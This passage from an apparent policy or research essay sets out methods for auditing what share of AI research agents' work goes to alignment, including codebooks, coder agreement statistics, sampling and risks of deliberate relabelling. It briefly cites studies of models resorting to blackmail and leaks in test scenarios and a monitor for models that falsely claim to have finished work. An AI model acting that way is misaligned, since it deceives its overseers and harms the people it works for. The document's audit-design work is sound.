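Safety also has several components, which capability may affect differently. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and identifies three separate abilities. Strictness in refusing requests had a correlation of only 0.01 with the ability behind TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, but 0.65 with an ability to handle harm that depends on context. So knowing that one kind of safety work overlaps with capabilities doesn't help much in judging whether another does.

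*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) is perhaps the most relevant study, because research agents act as well as answer questions. Wang, Han and colleagues tested up to 22 models and measured capability with two knowledge tests. Capability correlated at +0.60 with success on multi-step retail tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. In a larger group of about 40 models, the two safety correlations were −0.16 and +0.34, but the uncertainty was wide enough that neither may really have changed.

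Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety between developers. They don't treat this as causal, but it is what one would expect if some developers' alignment work changed how models behave without changing what they can do.

### Whether a usable line exists

Ren and colleagues describe a simple argument for expecting most alignment work to advance capabilities. If alignment means satisfying human preferences, and people prefer cleverer models, then alignment includes making models cleverer. They describe a similar argument about scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot fully check. Training very advanced systems at all will require better feedback than people can give, so research on such feedback is also capabilities research, though it is not yet urgent.

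The usual reply is that alignment concerns only how readily people can direct a system, not what the system can do. Ren and colleagues distrust both arguments until someone has measured the overlap between alignment and capabilities. But they think the two can be distinguished, and they define AI safety research as a set of goals that researchers can separate from general capability by measurement. Their results for jailbreaks and sycophancy suggest that such goals exist.

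The practical proposals from Dean and Larsen and from Westover and Sheffield also assume a usable line between alignment and capabilities work. Chan and colleagues largely avoid needing one, because their categories for compute are mostly stages of development, such as pre-training, post-training, evaluation and internal use of models. These stages are easier to tell apart, but they don't identify alignment work, since post-training (the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) can include training in both honesty and mathematics.

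The evidence suggests that auditors can usefully distinguish alignment work from capabilities work, though a lot of work is disputed. The disputed work includes preference training, general reward models and much of scalable oversight, while agent monitors and defences against jailbreaks are mostly undisputed. Whether the disputed work ruins an audit depends on how many chip-hours it uses, and no developer appears to have published that number.

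### A codebook with four categories

A codebook can give the disputed strip a category of its own. Coders, the people or programs that sort the sampled tasks, would answer two questions about each one:

- Does the task serve a project that aims to make AI systems act as intended, or to detect when they do not?
- If the task succeeded, would its direct result make a model able to do more, or make models faster or cheaper to train or run?

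| Category | Alignment aim? | Capability gain? | Hard cases that belong here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Yes | No | Training against jailbreaks; building a monitor for agents |
| Capabilities | No | Yes | Interpretability used to debug training; a reward model for working code |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Preference training; most general reward models; repairs to code that both teams use |
| Neither | No | No | Most dangerous-capability tests; filters in front of a model; office software |

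This scheme combines the intention and effect tests and uses subject matter only as a clue. No published codebook appears to use these four categories. Dean and Larsen's rule would count everything in "both" as capabilities.

The two questions need a few supporting rules. Coders should count only direct effects, so a monitor doesn't count as capabilities work just because it saves someone time. They should judge a task by what its requester could reasonably expect at the start, because otherwise every failed capabilities experiment would count as "neither". A support task should take the category of the project it supports, so repairing a team's experiment gets the same category as the experiment. Coders should also tag safety work within "neither" separately, so that readers can compare the result with developers' own figures for safety.

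Coders will still go wrong when a task's wording misstates its purpose, and no rule about categories can prevent that.

### Measuring agreement between coders

To find out whether the codebook works, two coders should sort the same tasks without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they sort 100 tasks with these invented results:

| Coder A ↓ / Coder B → | Alignment | Capabilities | Both | Neither | Total for A |
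|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Capabilities | 0 | 60 | 5 | 3 | 68 |
| Both | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| Neither | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 12 |
| Total for B | 7 | 68 | 13 | 12 | 100 |

The coders agree on 5 + 60 + 5 + 9 = 79 tasks. That sounds good, but two careless coders who both chose "capabilities" most of the time would also agree often. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this problem, removes the agreement that chance would produce. If each coder had kept the same totals but assigned the labels at random, the expected agreement would be

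(0.08 × 0.07) + (0.68 × 0.68) + (0.12 × 0.13) + (0.12 × 0.12) = 0.498.

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (0.79 − 0.498) ÷ (1 − 0.498) = 0.58.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If coder A had labelled every task "capabilities" without reading them, the two coders would still have agreed on 68 tasks, but kappa would have been 0. Wang and colleagues found this problem in R-Judge, a benchmark on which models judge whether records of agents' behaviour are unsafe. Always answering "unsafe" scored 0.690 on its main measure, higher than five of the 21 models that had given valid answers.

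The auditors can also use kappa to find which category causes the trouble. If they reduce the table to "both" against everything else, kappa falls to 0.31, while for "alignment" against everything else it is 0.64. They should rewrite the rules for "both", add examples, and test the new version on fresh tasks.

Two coders can agree on most labels and still be wrong, especially if they are copies of the same AI model. In a study of its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic had a model read each session's transcript and assign it one of nine kinds of work. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes in automatically recorded data. This is an encouraging precedent for machine coders, but it relied on code changes being something another system can record. No similar record shows whether a task was alignment work, so people would have to check those labels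 by reading.

Kappa also gives every task the same weight. A disagreement about one enormous training run may matter more than agreement on the other 99 tasks, so the coders should discuss the largest tasks one by one and record the reasons for each decision.

### Reporting a lower and an upper bound

The simplest way to handle "both" is to report a range instead of dividing it. If *a* is the share of effort in "alignment" and *b* is the share in "both", the auditor reports that alignment received between *a* (counting none of the mixed work) and *a* + *b* (counting all of it).

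If all 100 tasks in the example had used the same number of chip-hours, coder A's results would give a range from 8% to 20%, and coder B's a range from 7% to 20%. A more cautious auditor could allow for their disagreements as well. Both coders put 5 tasks in "alignment", and at least one coder put 25 tasks in either "alignment" or "both", so the cautious range runs from 5% to 25%. (It doesn't yet allow for the luck of the sample or for errors that both coders share, which need a separate correction.)

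An auditor can test some claims even with a range this wide. The range contradicts a developer's claim that 40% of its agents' work goes to alignment, and it supports a claim of at least 3%. It can't settle a claim of 15%, and the auditor should say so rather than count half the mixed work as alignment to get a single number. The width is also informative, because Gan's case for early commitment depends on how much safety work also advances capability, and *b* shows how much of it might.

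The auditor also has to state the denominator of each percentage. Leaving out the 12 tasks that coder A put in "neither" would raise A's range to between 9% and 23% with no change in the work. Reports already disagree about what Anthropic's 12% figure for July 2026 measures. Some describe it as safety's share of the research that AI led. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute. If EconoTimes is right, the 12% doesn't show how much of the agents' own work went to safety, and nobody can use it to calculate safety's share of the rest of the research.

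### An arbitrary line and changes over time

Somebody had to choose the two questions, and slightly different ones would give different shares. But a fixed codebook can show change even if it puts the line between categories in an odd place. Someone who thinks the "alignment" category is too narrow can still learn something if its share falls from 8% to 4% in a year under the same rules. Economists similarly disagree about what belongs in a price index but still use it to see whether prices are rising.

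The reply works only for claims about change. Amodei's "substantial fraction" and a legal minimum for safety research both concern levels, so moving the line between alignment and capabilities work could decide whether a company had told the truth or obeyed the law. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable unless the same rules are applied in the same way to all of them. Chan and colleagues warn that companies' compute figures could be impossible to compare if they categorise activities differently.

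Even claims about change can be wrong if developers learn how auditors separate alignment tasks from capabilities tasks. A company could divide a preference-training project into one set of tasks for honesty and another for helpfulness. In coder A's results, this split might move 6 of the 12 tasks in "both" into "alignment" and the other 6 into "capabilities". The lower bound would rise from 8% to 14%, and the upper bound would fall from 20% to 14%, even though the agents were doing the same work. When the lower bound rises sharply while "both" shrinks, auditors should read the tasks that moved before they report progress.

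A type of work can also shift from alignment to capabilities while the definitions of both stay the same. Ren and colleagues give the example of ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard for image-recognition models. It may once have measured a separate kind of robustness, but by 2024 its scores had a correlation of 97.9% with general accuracy. If coders kept counting work on such tests as alignment, the alignment share would include more and more capabilities work. If they reclassified it, part of any fall in the alignment share would come from the reclassification. Auditors can sort one period's tasks under both the old and the new rules and publish both results, so that readers can see how much of the change came from the rules.

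Machine coders make a similar problem likely, because developers replace their models every few months and a new model may apply the same rule differently. The auditors should keep a few hundred old tasks, with labels that people have agreed on, and have each new model sort those first. If the labels on the old tasks shift, the auditors can't treat a similar shift on new tasks as a change in the developer's priorities.

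## Whether a task description reveals the task's purpose

Suppose two researchers at the same company each tell an agent to "speed up this data loader", the program that feeds examples to a model during training. One studies how models deceive, and her experiments spend most of their time waiting for data. The other wants to train the company's next model more cheaply. Both agents make the same change to their own copies of the code, and their transcripts are nearly identical. Under the codebook, a support task takes the category of the project it supports, so the first task is alignment work and the second is capabilities work.

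An auditor can't tell these tasks apart by reading the instruction, and the rest of the transcript may not help. The instruction "Find inputs on which the model fails" raises the same problem. The table separates the wording of the instruction, what the agent did, why the requester wanted it done, and how people later used the result.

| Instruction | What the agent did | Why the requester wanted it | How people used the result |
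|---|---|---|---|
| "Speed up this data loader" | Made it read files in parallel | To finish experiments on deception sooner | In those experiments |
| "Speed up this data loader" | Made it read files in parallel | To train the next model more cheaply | In the next large training run |
| "Find inputs on which the model fails" | Wrote 10,000 questions and kept the 600 that the model got wrong | To test a monitor for false answers | In the monitor's test set |
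| "Find inputs on which the model fails" | Wrote 10,000 questions and kept the 600 that the model got wrong | To raise the model's score | As training data |

A transcript normally contains the instruction and the agent's actions. Evidence of later use may exist in other systems. The requester's reason may not be written down anywhere, although the codebook depends on it more than on the instruction, the actions, or the later use.

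How a task's results are later used is good evidence of the task's purpose, but the two can differ. Suppose a researcher collects 600 failing inputs to test a monitor, and a capabilities team finds them a month later and trains on them. The purpose of collecting them was still to test the monitor. Some results can serve opposite purposes from the start. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI systems that find software vulnerabilities, which could help both defenders and attackers.

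Real instructions usually contain more clues than these. A researcher would probably name the model, the folder and the script that defines what counts as a failure, and any of these might identify the project. Pairs of identical descriptions are therefore the worst case, and no developer appears to have published how common they are.

### Small tasks, mixed motives and false labels

Auditors can misjudge a task's purpose when the task is too small to show it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a message that reads only "10 more", which makes sense only if one knows that the user had earlier asked for three cultural activities to do with teenagers. Research agents produce many such fragments when they split up their work. Auditors need more context to classify these fragments, and those who guess without it will tend to guess "capabilities",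 since most of the work is capabilities work.

Context can't help an auditor identify a single purpose when the purpose is mixed. A researcher may want failing inputs partly to test a monitor and partly to improve the next model, or may not have decided yet. These tasks belong in the codebook's "both" category, and putting them in another category would be an error.

The third source of error is deliberate relabelling, where someone describes capabilities work as alignment work because an auditor is counting. This is more dangerous than the other two because it consistently biases the count toward alignment work, and because whoever wrote the task description may also have written the context the auditor consults.

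Mislabelling tasks is also a more efficient way to cheat than leaving them out. If alignment really takes 6% of the agents' chip-hours, a company could report 12% by relabelling about one in 16 of its capabilities chip-hours as alignment. To report 12% by omitting capabilities tasks, it would have to leave out half of all the chip-hours. Relabelling also wouldn't show up in a comparison with metered compute, because it doesn't change the total.

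### The case for expecting relabelling

The argument that developers will relabel tasks once outsiders watch the effort share has four premises:

1. Somebody at the developer gains when the measured alignment share rises.
2. Changing the description of a task costs less than changing the research.
3. The auditors' classification depends on descriptions that the people who gain can write.
4. Those people expect that nobody will catch them, or that little will happen if somebody does.

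If all four hold, the measured share will rise without a matching rise in alignment work.

The first premise is fairly weak today. Anthropic published a figure of 6%, and a company inflating its share of safety research probably wouldn't have published one that low. But the incentive to inflate the share would grow quickly if a government set a minimum, or if customers and staff began to compare companies on this figure.

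The person who gains can be an ordinary employee. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large medical-device company in China whose managers wanted staff to use an internal AI assistant. Only 14.8% of employees tried it in the first month. The company then required about 5,000 people to submit at least 200 queries a month, with a warning for the first failure and a 200-yuan fine for repeated ones. Use rose sharply, but 31% of the queries were exact repeats, personal or otherwise off-task. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries. When branches later lowered the target to 100, employees submitted about 29 fewer queries a month, of which about 26 had been repeats or off-task.

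Management hadn't planned any of this, and its own usage figures became misleading. The same could happen at an AI developer. If the chief executive promises that a tenth of the agents' work will go to alignment and passes the target down, team leaders may find that projects with "oversight" in the title get chips sooner, and title their projects accordingly. The company could then unknowingly overstate the share of work that goes to alignment.

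The medical-device company's logs also suggest some warning signs. Employees did much of their querying at the end of the month, when each workday accounted for 7–8% of the month's queries, against about 3% in the first half. If a law required a 10% alignment share, auditors should look harder at a company that reported 10.2% every quarter, with a rush of newly labelled alignment tasks in each quarter's last weeks. (A company that honestly managed its spending to meet the minimum might report 10.2% too, so this would be a reason to look and not a finding.)

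The second premise is hard to dispute. Agents make relabelling even easier, because one line in their standing instructions could make all of them describe their work as oversight research. That line would be damning if an auditor read it, which is a good reason to include standing instructions in the records.

Auditors have some control over the third premise, since they can look at more than descriptions. This also bears on the fourth. A false label has to agree with everything else the company writes down about the work. Suppose a company wants to pass off a project that makes training 10% cheaper as oversight research. It would have to deal with at least the following:

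- **Project codes.** If the company charges the work to the oversight team, that team's manager will see a large overspend. If it doesn't, the code contradicts the label.
- **Messages.** The researchers will have spent months discussing training costs, and probably celebrated when they reached 10%.
- **Merged code.** The change will end up in the main training program, where reviewers approved it because it was faster.
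- **Staff accounts.** Everybody on the project knows what it was for, and some of them will have mentioned the saving when they asked for a promotion.

The company also needs accurate versions of most of these things to run its business, so faking them would require keeping a second, false set of records. Each person who knew about the false set could expose it. This makes large-scale fraud unattractive, at least in a company whose staff talk to journalists and move to its competitors.

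The reply is much weaker when the false label is half true. A team that trains a model on people's preferences can describe the project by its effect on honesty and leave out its effect on coding. Every message about honesty will be genuine, so the auditor will find no contradiction. A company that wanted to report a higher share of alignment work would therefore most likely relabel tasks that belong in "both". Reporting a range limits the effect, because moving a task from "both" to "alignment" does not change the upper bound.

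Agents may also make it easier to keep a false story consistent, since they can rewrite a thousand project documents overnight. Publishing a daily fingerprint of the records would make that harder. An auditor who sees only transcripts can't use any of these checks, because comparing a label with budgets, messages, code and staff accounts requires access to all four.

### What software can recover from usage logs

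Developers have been sorting AI usage logs automatically for about two years. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this. A model summarises each conversation, the system groups similar summaries, and a model names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy. The team ran it on one million conversations with Claude, and the largest category was web and mobile app development, with over 10% of them.

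In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations generated from a known list of topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Research agents' transcripts can be millions of tokens long, so each would cost far more to process, but a developer could afford it.

Clio's test is unusual because the team knew the correct topic of each conversation. But the model that wrote the conversations was told to write about those topics, and wasn't told to make one topic look like another.

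Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A model labelled each message, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and no person read any of them. The labels covered 24 topics, whether the message was part of paid work, and whether the user was asking for information, wanted something done, or was expressing a view or feeling. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to work.

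The OpenAI team acknowledged that many of its categories concern the user's intention, so "we never directly observe the ground truth", and the labels are the best guesses a reader could make. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the study, points out that the check against human labels used only 149 conversations and that the human labellers often disagreed with one another. Its author also tried the prompt for classifying conversations as work or not on an invented conversation that was about work until a casual final message, and the model classed it as not work.

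For one of its later studies of the same kind, Anthropic sampled 4,459,238 Claude conversations from April 2025. It used public conversations to revise its definitions until people and Claude agreed on more than 80% of labels. This is a sensible way to improve definitions, but a team that revises until it passes a threshold should test the final version on fresh data, because some of the agreement may be luck.

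The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations into work, coursework and personal use. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) tested this scheme outside the company in *How People Use ChatGPT* (the same title as OpenAI's study). They collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and one author labelled 194 conversations by hand without seeing the model's answers. They used the same method to test OpenAI's distinction between asking, doing and expressing.

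Other researchers have measured agreement on labels that range from plain to highly interpretive. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), two people and a model sorted 100 requests for advice by topic. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people judged whether each of 100 messages treated the AI as a collaborator or gave it directions. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), the two authors judged whether the AI had completed the user's task in up to 300 conversations. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each study except *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, for which it gives Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two coders.

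| What the label describes | Source | Between people | Between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, coursework or personal | Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Not measured | 0.82 |
| Topic, 7 categories | *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Topic, 25 categories | *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* | 0.70 | 0.55 and 0.57 |
| Topic of ChatGPT use | Thoughtful Technologist | 0.46 | Not given |
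| Asking, doing or expressing | Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Not measured | 0.55 |
| Collaborating or directing | *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Whether the AI completed the task | *Adopt ≠ Adapt* | 0.25 | 0.12 and 0.29 |
| Quality of the interaction | Thoughtful Technologist | 0.13 | Not given |

These figures come from different samples and different numbers of categories, so small differences between them mean little. Still, models mostly recover what a conversation is about, and both models and people do worse when the label requires a judgement about what was going on between the user and the AI. A classifier may also measure something other than what its label describes. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found that its model's labels for whether a task was complete mostly reflected whether the task was concrete enough to complete.

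The figure of 0.82 is the most encouraging result for a task audit, because "work, coursework or personal" is a kind of purpose. But the model's most common error is discouraging. In 15 of the 194 conversations, it labelled personal use as work, which made up roughly two thirds of its errors. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute this to people using the language of work for personal requests. Those people had no reason to mislead anyone, but a research team that did could write capabilities requests in the language of oversight.

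The 0.82 also measures agreement between the model and another reader of the same text, and the same wording could mislead both. *Authors Should Annotate* (Ma, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) argues that "Intent cannot be intuited from text alone," and that third parties who label a text are inferring what its author had in mind. Taken literally, the first claim is too strong, since people often guess intentions from text correctly. But finding out how often the guesses are wrong does require comparing them with the requester's own account or other evidence of the purpose.

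Gong and colleagues come closest to testing a classifier in a setting where people gained by producing misleading records. Their model sorted queries by how closely they related to work, and on 1,000 queries it agreed well with the majority label of three human labellers (kappa 0.82). They gave the model each employee's position, branch and department, which suggests that an auditor's classifier should also get the requester's team and project, at least as clues.

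The employees had little reason to disguise their queries, though. They were judged on the number of queries, which the assistant's interface displayed, and headquarters didn't review the content even when it decided to lower the target. Someone who needed 40 more queries could paste the same question 40 times, so a classifier that catches this is catching people who weren't hiding what they did. None of these studies tested whether software or people can identify a task's purpose when the person who wrote the task benefits from their getting it wrong.

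A developer could fairly easily test how well auditors can infer a task's purpose from its description. It could pick several hundred finished tasks whose purposes nobody disputes and record each purpose in a sealed note. A team of its own researchers would rewrite the instructions for half of the capabilities tasks to disguise their purpose, earning a bonus for each one the auditors mistook for alignment work. The auditors would sort the whole set by purpose, first from the instructions alone and then with more context, which would show how much each kind of context helped. Nobody appears to have published a test like this.

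Clio offers one reason to think auditors would do better than chance. Tamkin and colleagues used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, a pattern invisible in any single conversation. Relabelled tasks might also stand out as a group. If 200 tasks labelled "oversight" all use the same code and data as the company's main training runs, an auditor should ask why.

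### Four ways to learn more about one task

When a transcript doesn't make a task's purpose clear, an auditor can read the parent task, follow the output to where people used it, ask the requester, or check again months later. Each step is more intrusive than the one before and exposes more of the company's research, which has a commercial cost. The auditors could read the parent task for every record in the sample and save the other steps for the largest tasks and for some chosen at random, since a well-disguised task won't look suspicious.

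A research agent might be told, "Find 2,000 inputs on which the new checkpoint fails, and save them with its answers." A checkpoint is a saved version of a model in training. In this example, the transcript shows that the agent wrote thousands of programming exercises, ran them through the model and kept those that a scoring script marked as failures, using 900 chip-hours. Most people classifying the task by purpose would probably choose "capabilities", because the exercises are about programming.

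The instruction came from another agent, whose own task (the parent task) was to collect cases in which the model says it has finished work that it hasn't. That task came from a researcher's request for a monitor to catch false reports of success. The 900 chip-hours now look like alignment work. Tracing the instruction back took two more records, both of which the company already held. The same check will reveal the purpose of many tasks that are too small to show it on their own. It does little against relabelling, because a person who words a task to please an auditor can word the parent task the same way.

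The company's file logs show that two later jobs read the 2,000 inputs the task produced. One put 300 of them in a test set for the monitor, and the other put the remaining 1,700 in the training data for a coding model. The task may therefore belong in "both", unless the second team just reused a file made for another purpose.

Developers would need to tag agents' outputs to make this kind of tracing routine. Chan and colleagues propose a pipeline for doing so, though their aim is to measure how many outputs have defects and when people discover them. They expect it to be awkward because people and AI systems often produce an output together. Tracing also works only for things that leave a record. If an agent finds that a training method fails, another team can change its plans in response without anyone copying a file.

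The researcher who requested the task says she wanted to build a monitor. The auditor asks why she needed 2,000 inputs when the monitor's test set has only 300. She explains that, before the task began, the coding team had asked her for any failures she could spare. Both uses were planned, so the task belongs in the "both" category.

Reading the transcript could not have produced that answer, which is the point Ma and colleagues make about intent. But their case for asking authors assumes that authors have no stake in the label. A researcher may have one, so the auditor should ask soon after the task, before the researcher knows how anyone has classified it, and should put the same question to the coding team separately. If an agent chose the task itself, there will be nobody to ask, because its session has ended and a new copy of the model would only be guessing from the same transcript.

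Six months later, the auditor finds that the researcher's team ran the monitor once and dropped it, while the 1,700 inputs were used to train two successive models. The label shouldn't change, because the codebook classifies a task by what the requester could reasonably expect at the start. Research often fails, and one abandoned monitor is weak evidence that nobody meant to use it. The evidence would be much stronger if the auditor went back to 40 tasks that the company had called alignment work and found that 30 had contributed only to training data. The auditor would then have good reason to doubt the other labels from the same teams, even for tasks whose instructions, parent tasks and requesters had all indicated the same purpose.

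## From a sample to an estimate of effort

After auditors sort the sampled tasks, they have to turn the labels into a percentage, which depends on what they count. For example, a hypothetical log of 1,000 tasks might contain 300 alignment tasks that each use 1 million tokens and 20 chip-hours, and 700 capabilities tasks that each use 3 million tokens and 200 chip-hours.

| Unit | Alignment | Capabilities | Alignment share | What the share describes |
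|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 | 700 | 30% | What the agents had to do |
| Tokens | 300 million | 2,100 million | 12.5% | What the agents spent their reading and writing on |
| Chip-hours | 6,000 | 140,000 | 4.1% | Where the processing power went |

A press officer could quote the 30% and a critic the 4%, and both would be telling the truth about the same agents.

### Which unit fits which claim

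If a developer claims that it often assigns agents to alignment, the auditor should count tasks, preferably only the human instructions at the top of each tree of tasks. The count is a poor measure of effort, both because companies can split tasks and because the amount of work per instruction varies. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, reports that the agent did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject. Ten instructions from an expert on deception could therefore represent more work than ten from a newcomer to the training team.

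Tokens are the better unit for a claim about the agents' own labour because they are the closest equivalent to hours worked, but they are still a rough measure. An agent that reads the same million-token codebase three times uses 3 million tokens and probably learns little after the first reading. A token from a large model also takes more processing than one from a small model, so a team that uses small models will appear to do more work when measured in tokens than in chip-hours.

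Chip-hours are a suitable unit for claims about resources, including any legal minimum or cap on compute. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research needs audited reports of compute use, even if the limit doesn't mention compute, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

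But some chips do more work per hour than others, so Dean and Larsen would weight each job by the quality of its chips and publish the conversion ratios. For example, if the alignment agents in the invented log used old chips that did half as much per hour as everyone else's, their 6,000 chip-hours would count as 3,000, and their share would fall from 4.1% to 2.1%.

Measuring effort in chip-hours also understates work that uses little compute. Westover and Sheffield treat such work as negligible, which is reasonable if the aim is to slow AI progress by restricting compute. It is much less reasonable for a claim about alignment, since Anthropic's nine-agent safety project cost only $18,000, too little to change any large developer's rounded total. Anthropic cautioned that its own 6% figure for safety's share of compute doesn't directly reflect how much effort goes into safety, according to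 IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site.

It makes sense to report the token share and the chip-hour share side by side. If they are far apart, readers learn that alignment agents run smaller experiments than other agents.

None of the three units measures progress. Chan and colleagues note that an efficiency breakthrough can reduce the compute an activity needs, and that the time people spend on research is an imperfect guide to what they produce. If the alignment team in the invented log found a way to run the same experiments with half the chip-hours, its measured share would fall to 2.1% even though it had become more productive. A team's share would rise if its agents spent a month repeating a failed experiment.

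### Drawing tasks in proportion to their size

The simplest way to choose tasks is a simple random sample, in which every task on the full list has the same chance of selection. This works well for counting tasks, but badly for estimating tokens or chip-hours if a few tasks are much larger than the rest, as is probably the case. The illustrative log accompanying Dean and Larsen's proposal has a research job of 96,000 chip-hours alongside an entry of 310.

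Suppose a developer's agents carried out a million tasks in a quarter, and 1% of the tasks used 60% of the tokens. A simple random sample of 400 would contain about 4 of these large tasks, with a 2% chance of containing none. If it contained 4, they would typically account for 60% of the tokens in the sample, or about 15% each. Relabelling one of them would move the estimated alignment share by about 15 percentage points, compared with an average of about 0.1 points for each of the other 396 tasks.

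The auditor can avoid this by drawing tokens instead of tasks. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put the tasks in a fixed order and number their tokens consecutively. If the first task used 2 million tokens and the second used 5 million, the first has numbers 1 to 2,000,000 and the second has numbers 2,000,001 to 7,000,000.
2. Draw 400 random numbers between 1 and the total number of tokens.
3. For each number, read and sort the task that contains that token. If two numbers fall in the same task, count it twice.
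4. Divide the number of draws that landed on alignment tasks by 400. The result estimates alignment's share of tokens, with no further weighting.

With token-weighted sampling, about 240 of the 400 draws would land on the large tasks. If alignment is equally common among large and small tasks, a simple random sample of 400 estimates alignment's share of tokens about as precisely as 11 token-weighted draws would.

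Financial auditors have used this method for decades under the name monetary-unit sampling. International Standard on Auditing 530, which covers audit sampling, describes how an auditor can sample individual units of money in an account and then examine the invoice or balance that contains each one. According to the standard, this directs the auditor's effort to the larger items and can allow a smaller sample. The method's known weakness is that an item with an understated value has too small a chance of selection. In a task audit, the same problem arises when a task's recorded tokens or chip-hours are too low.

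Stratified sampling is another solution. The auditor divides the list into groups (strata), samples each one separately, and combines the results according to each group's share of the tokens. In the example, the auditor might read 200 of the large tasks and 200 of the small ones. If alignment accounted for 10% of the large tasks and 35% of the small ones, and tasks within each group were of similar size, the estimate would be

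(0.60 × 10%) + (0.40 × 35%) = 20%.

This is slightly more precise than 400 token-weighted draws, with a margin of error of 3.6 points instead of 3.9. More importantly, the auditor can guarantee enough tasks from a group that matters, such as one computing cluster or one month. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that companies look for defects in agents' work by examining randomly selected code changes and analyses, and report the defects separately for each level of human oversight.

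An auditor can combine the two methods by reading every task above some very large size and drawing the rest in proportion to tokens. Otherwise, a task that used 5% of all tokens would account for about 20 of the 400 draws, and the auditor would learn nothing new from the repeats.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests a blunter approach, in which inspectors look first at the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are capabilities research. This is a good way to find a large forbidden training run, but it can't estimate an effort share because smaller jobs have no chance of being selected. A company could also avoid inspection by splitting one large job into fifty moderate ones. This wouldn't work against token-weighted draws, since the fifty jobs together contain as many tokens as the original.

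An auditor who sampled tasks by tokens can also estimate alignment's share of chip-hours by weighting each draw by the task's chip-hours per token. In the invented log of 1,000 tasks, 400 token-weighted draws would include about 50 draws of alignment tasks and 350 of capabilities tasks. Alignment tasks use 20 chip-hours per million tokens and capabilities tasks use about 67, so alignment's share of chip-hours is (50 × 20) ÷ (50 × 20 + 350 × 66.7), or 4.1%, as before. With real tasks, the ratio of chip-hours to tokens could vary by a factor of thousands, in which case a few draws would again dominate the estimate and the auditor would do better to draw a separate sample by chip-hours.

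### The margin of error

Two auditors who each made 400 random draws from the same list would get slightly different answers. The margin of error describes how different they are likely to be. If *q* is the share of draws that the coders labelled as alignment and *n* is the number of independent draws, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*) ÷ *n*).

With *q* = 20% and *n* = 400, the margin of error is 3.9 percentage points, so the auditor would report a range from about 16% to 24%. If the auditor repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the share that the same coders would have found by reading everything.

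The formula does not include the size of the full list, so 400 draws from 30 million tasks are as informative as 400 draws from 30,000. That is why this kind of audit is feasible. Halving the margin of error, however, takes four times as many draws.

| Draws | Margin of error at a measured share of 20% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 points |
| 400 | 3.9 points |
| 1,600 | 2.0 points |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points |

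An auditor needs more draws when the true figure is closer to the claimed limit. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by a year. An auditor checking such a cap on capabilities work would need about 450 draws to show that a company at 12% was complying, and about 4,600 for a company at 14%. A regulator who wants audits to require few draws should therefore expect companies to stay well below the limit.

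The margin of error covers only the uncertainty from random sampling, which is often not the main source of doubt. IT之家 reports that, for its index of how much AI research Claude performs, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. If the headline figure of 26% were a simple share of 15,000 independent draws, its margin would be only 0.7 percentage points. There are two more serious questions that a larger sample would not answer. One is whether those documents represent the company's work fairly. The other is whether Claude correctly assessed how people carried out the tasks and a separate Claude model graded them correctly.

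An estimate can depend heavily on how the data are analyzed. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace, but Lorica notes that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. In the invented log, the choice of unit alone moves the alignment share by 26 points, more than six times the sampling margin from 400 draws. An auditor who chooses the unit, categories and method after seeing the labels could change the result substantially, even without meaning to. The auditor should write these choices down beforehand and publish the results under the main alternatives.

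Readers also need the design, because a percentage is hard to assess without it. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models, METR (2026) concluded that the cited results were little evidence about the overall risk. This was partly because of the sample size, how the questions were framed, and how finely they distinguished between answers. Anyone publishing an effort share should expect similar criticism.

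### Correcting for sorting mistakes

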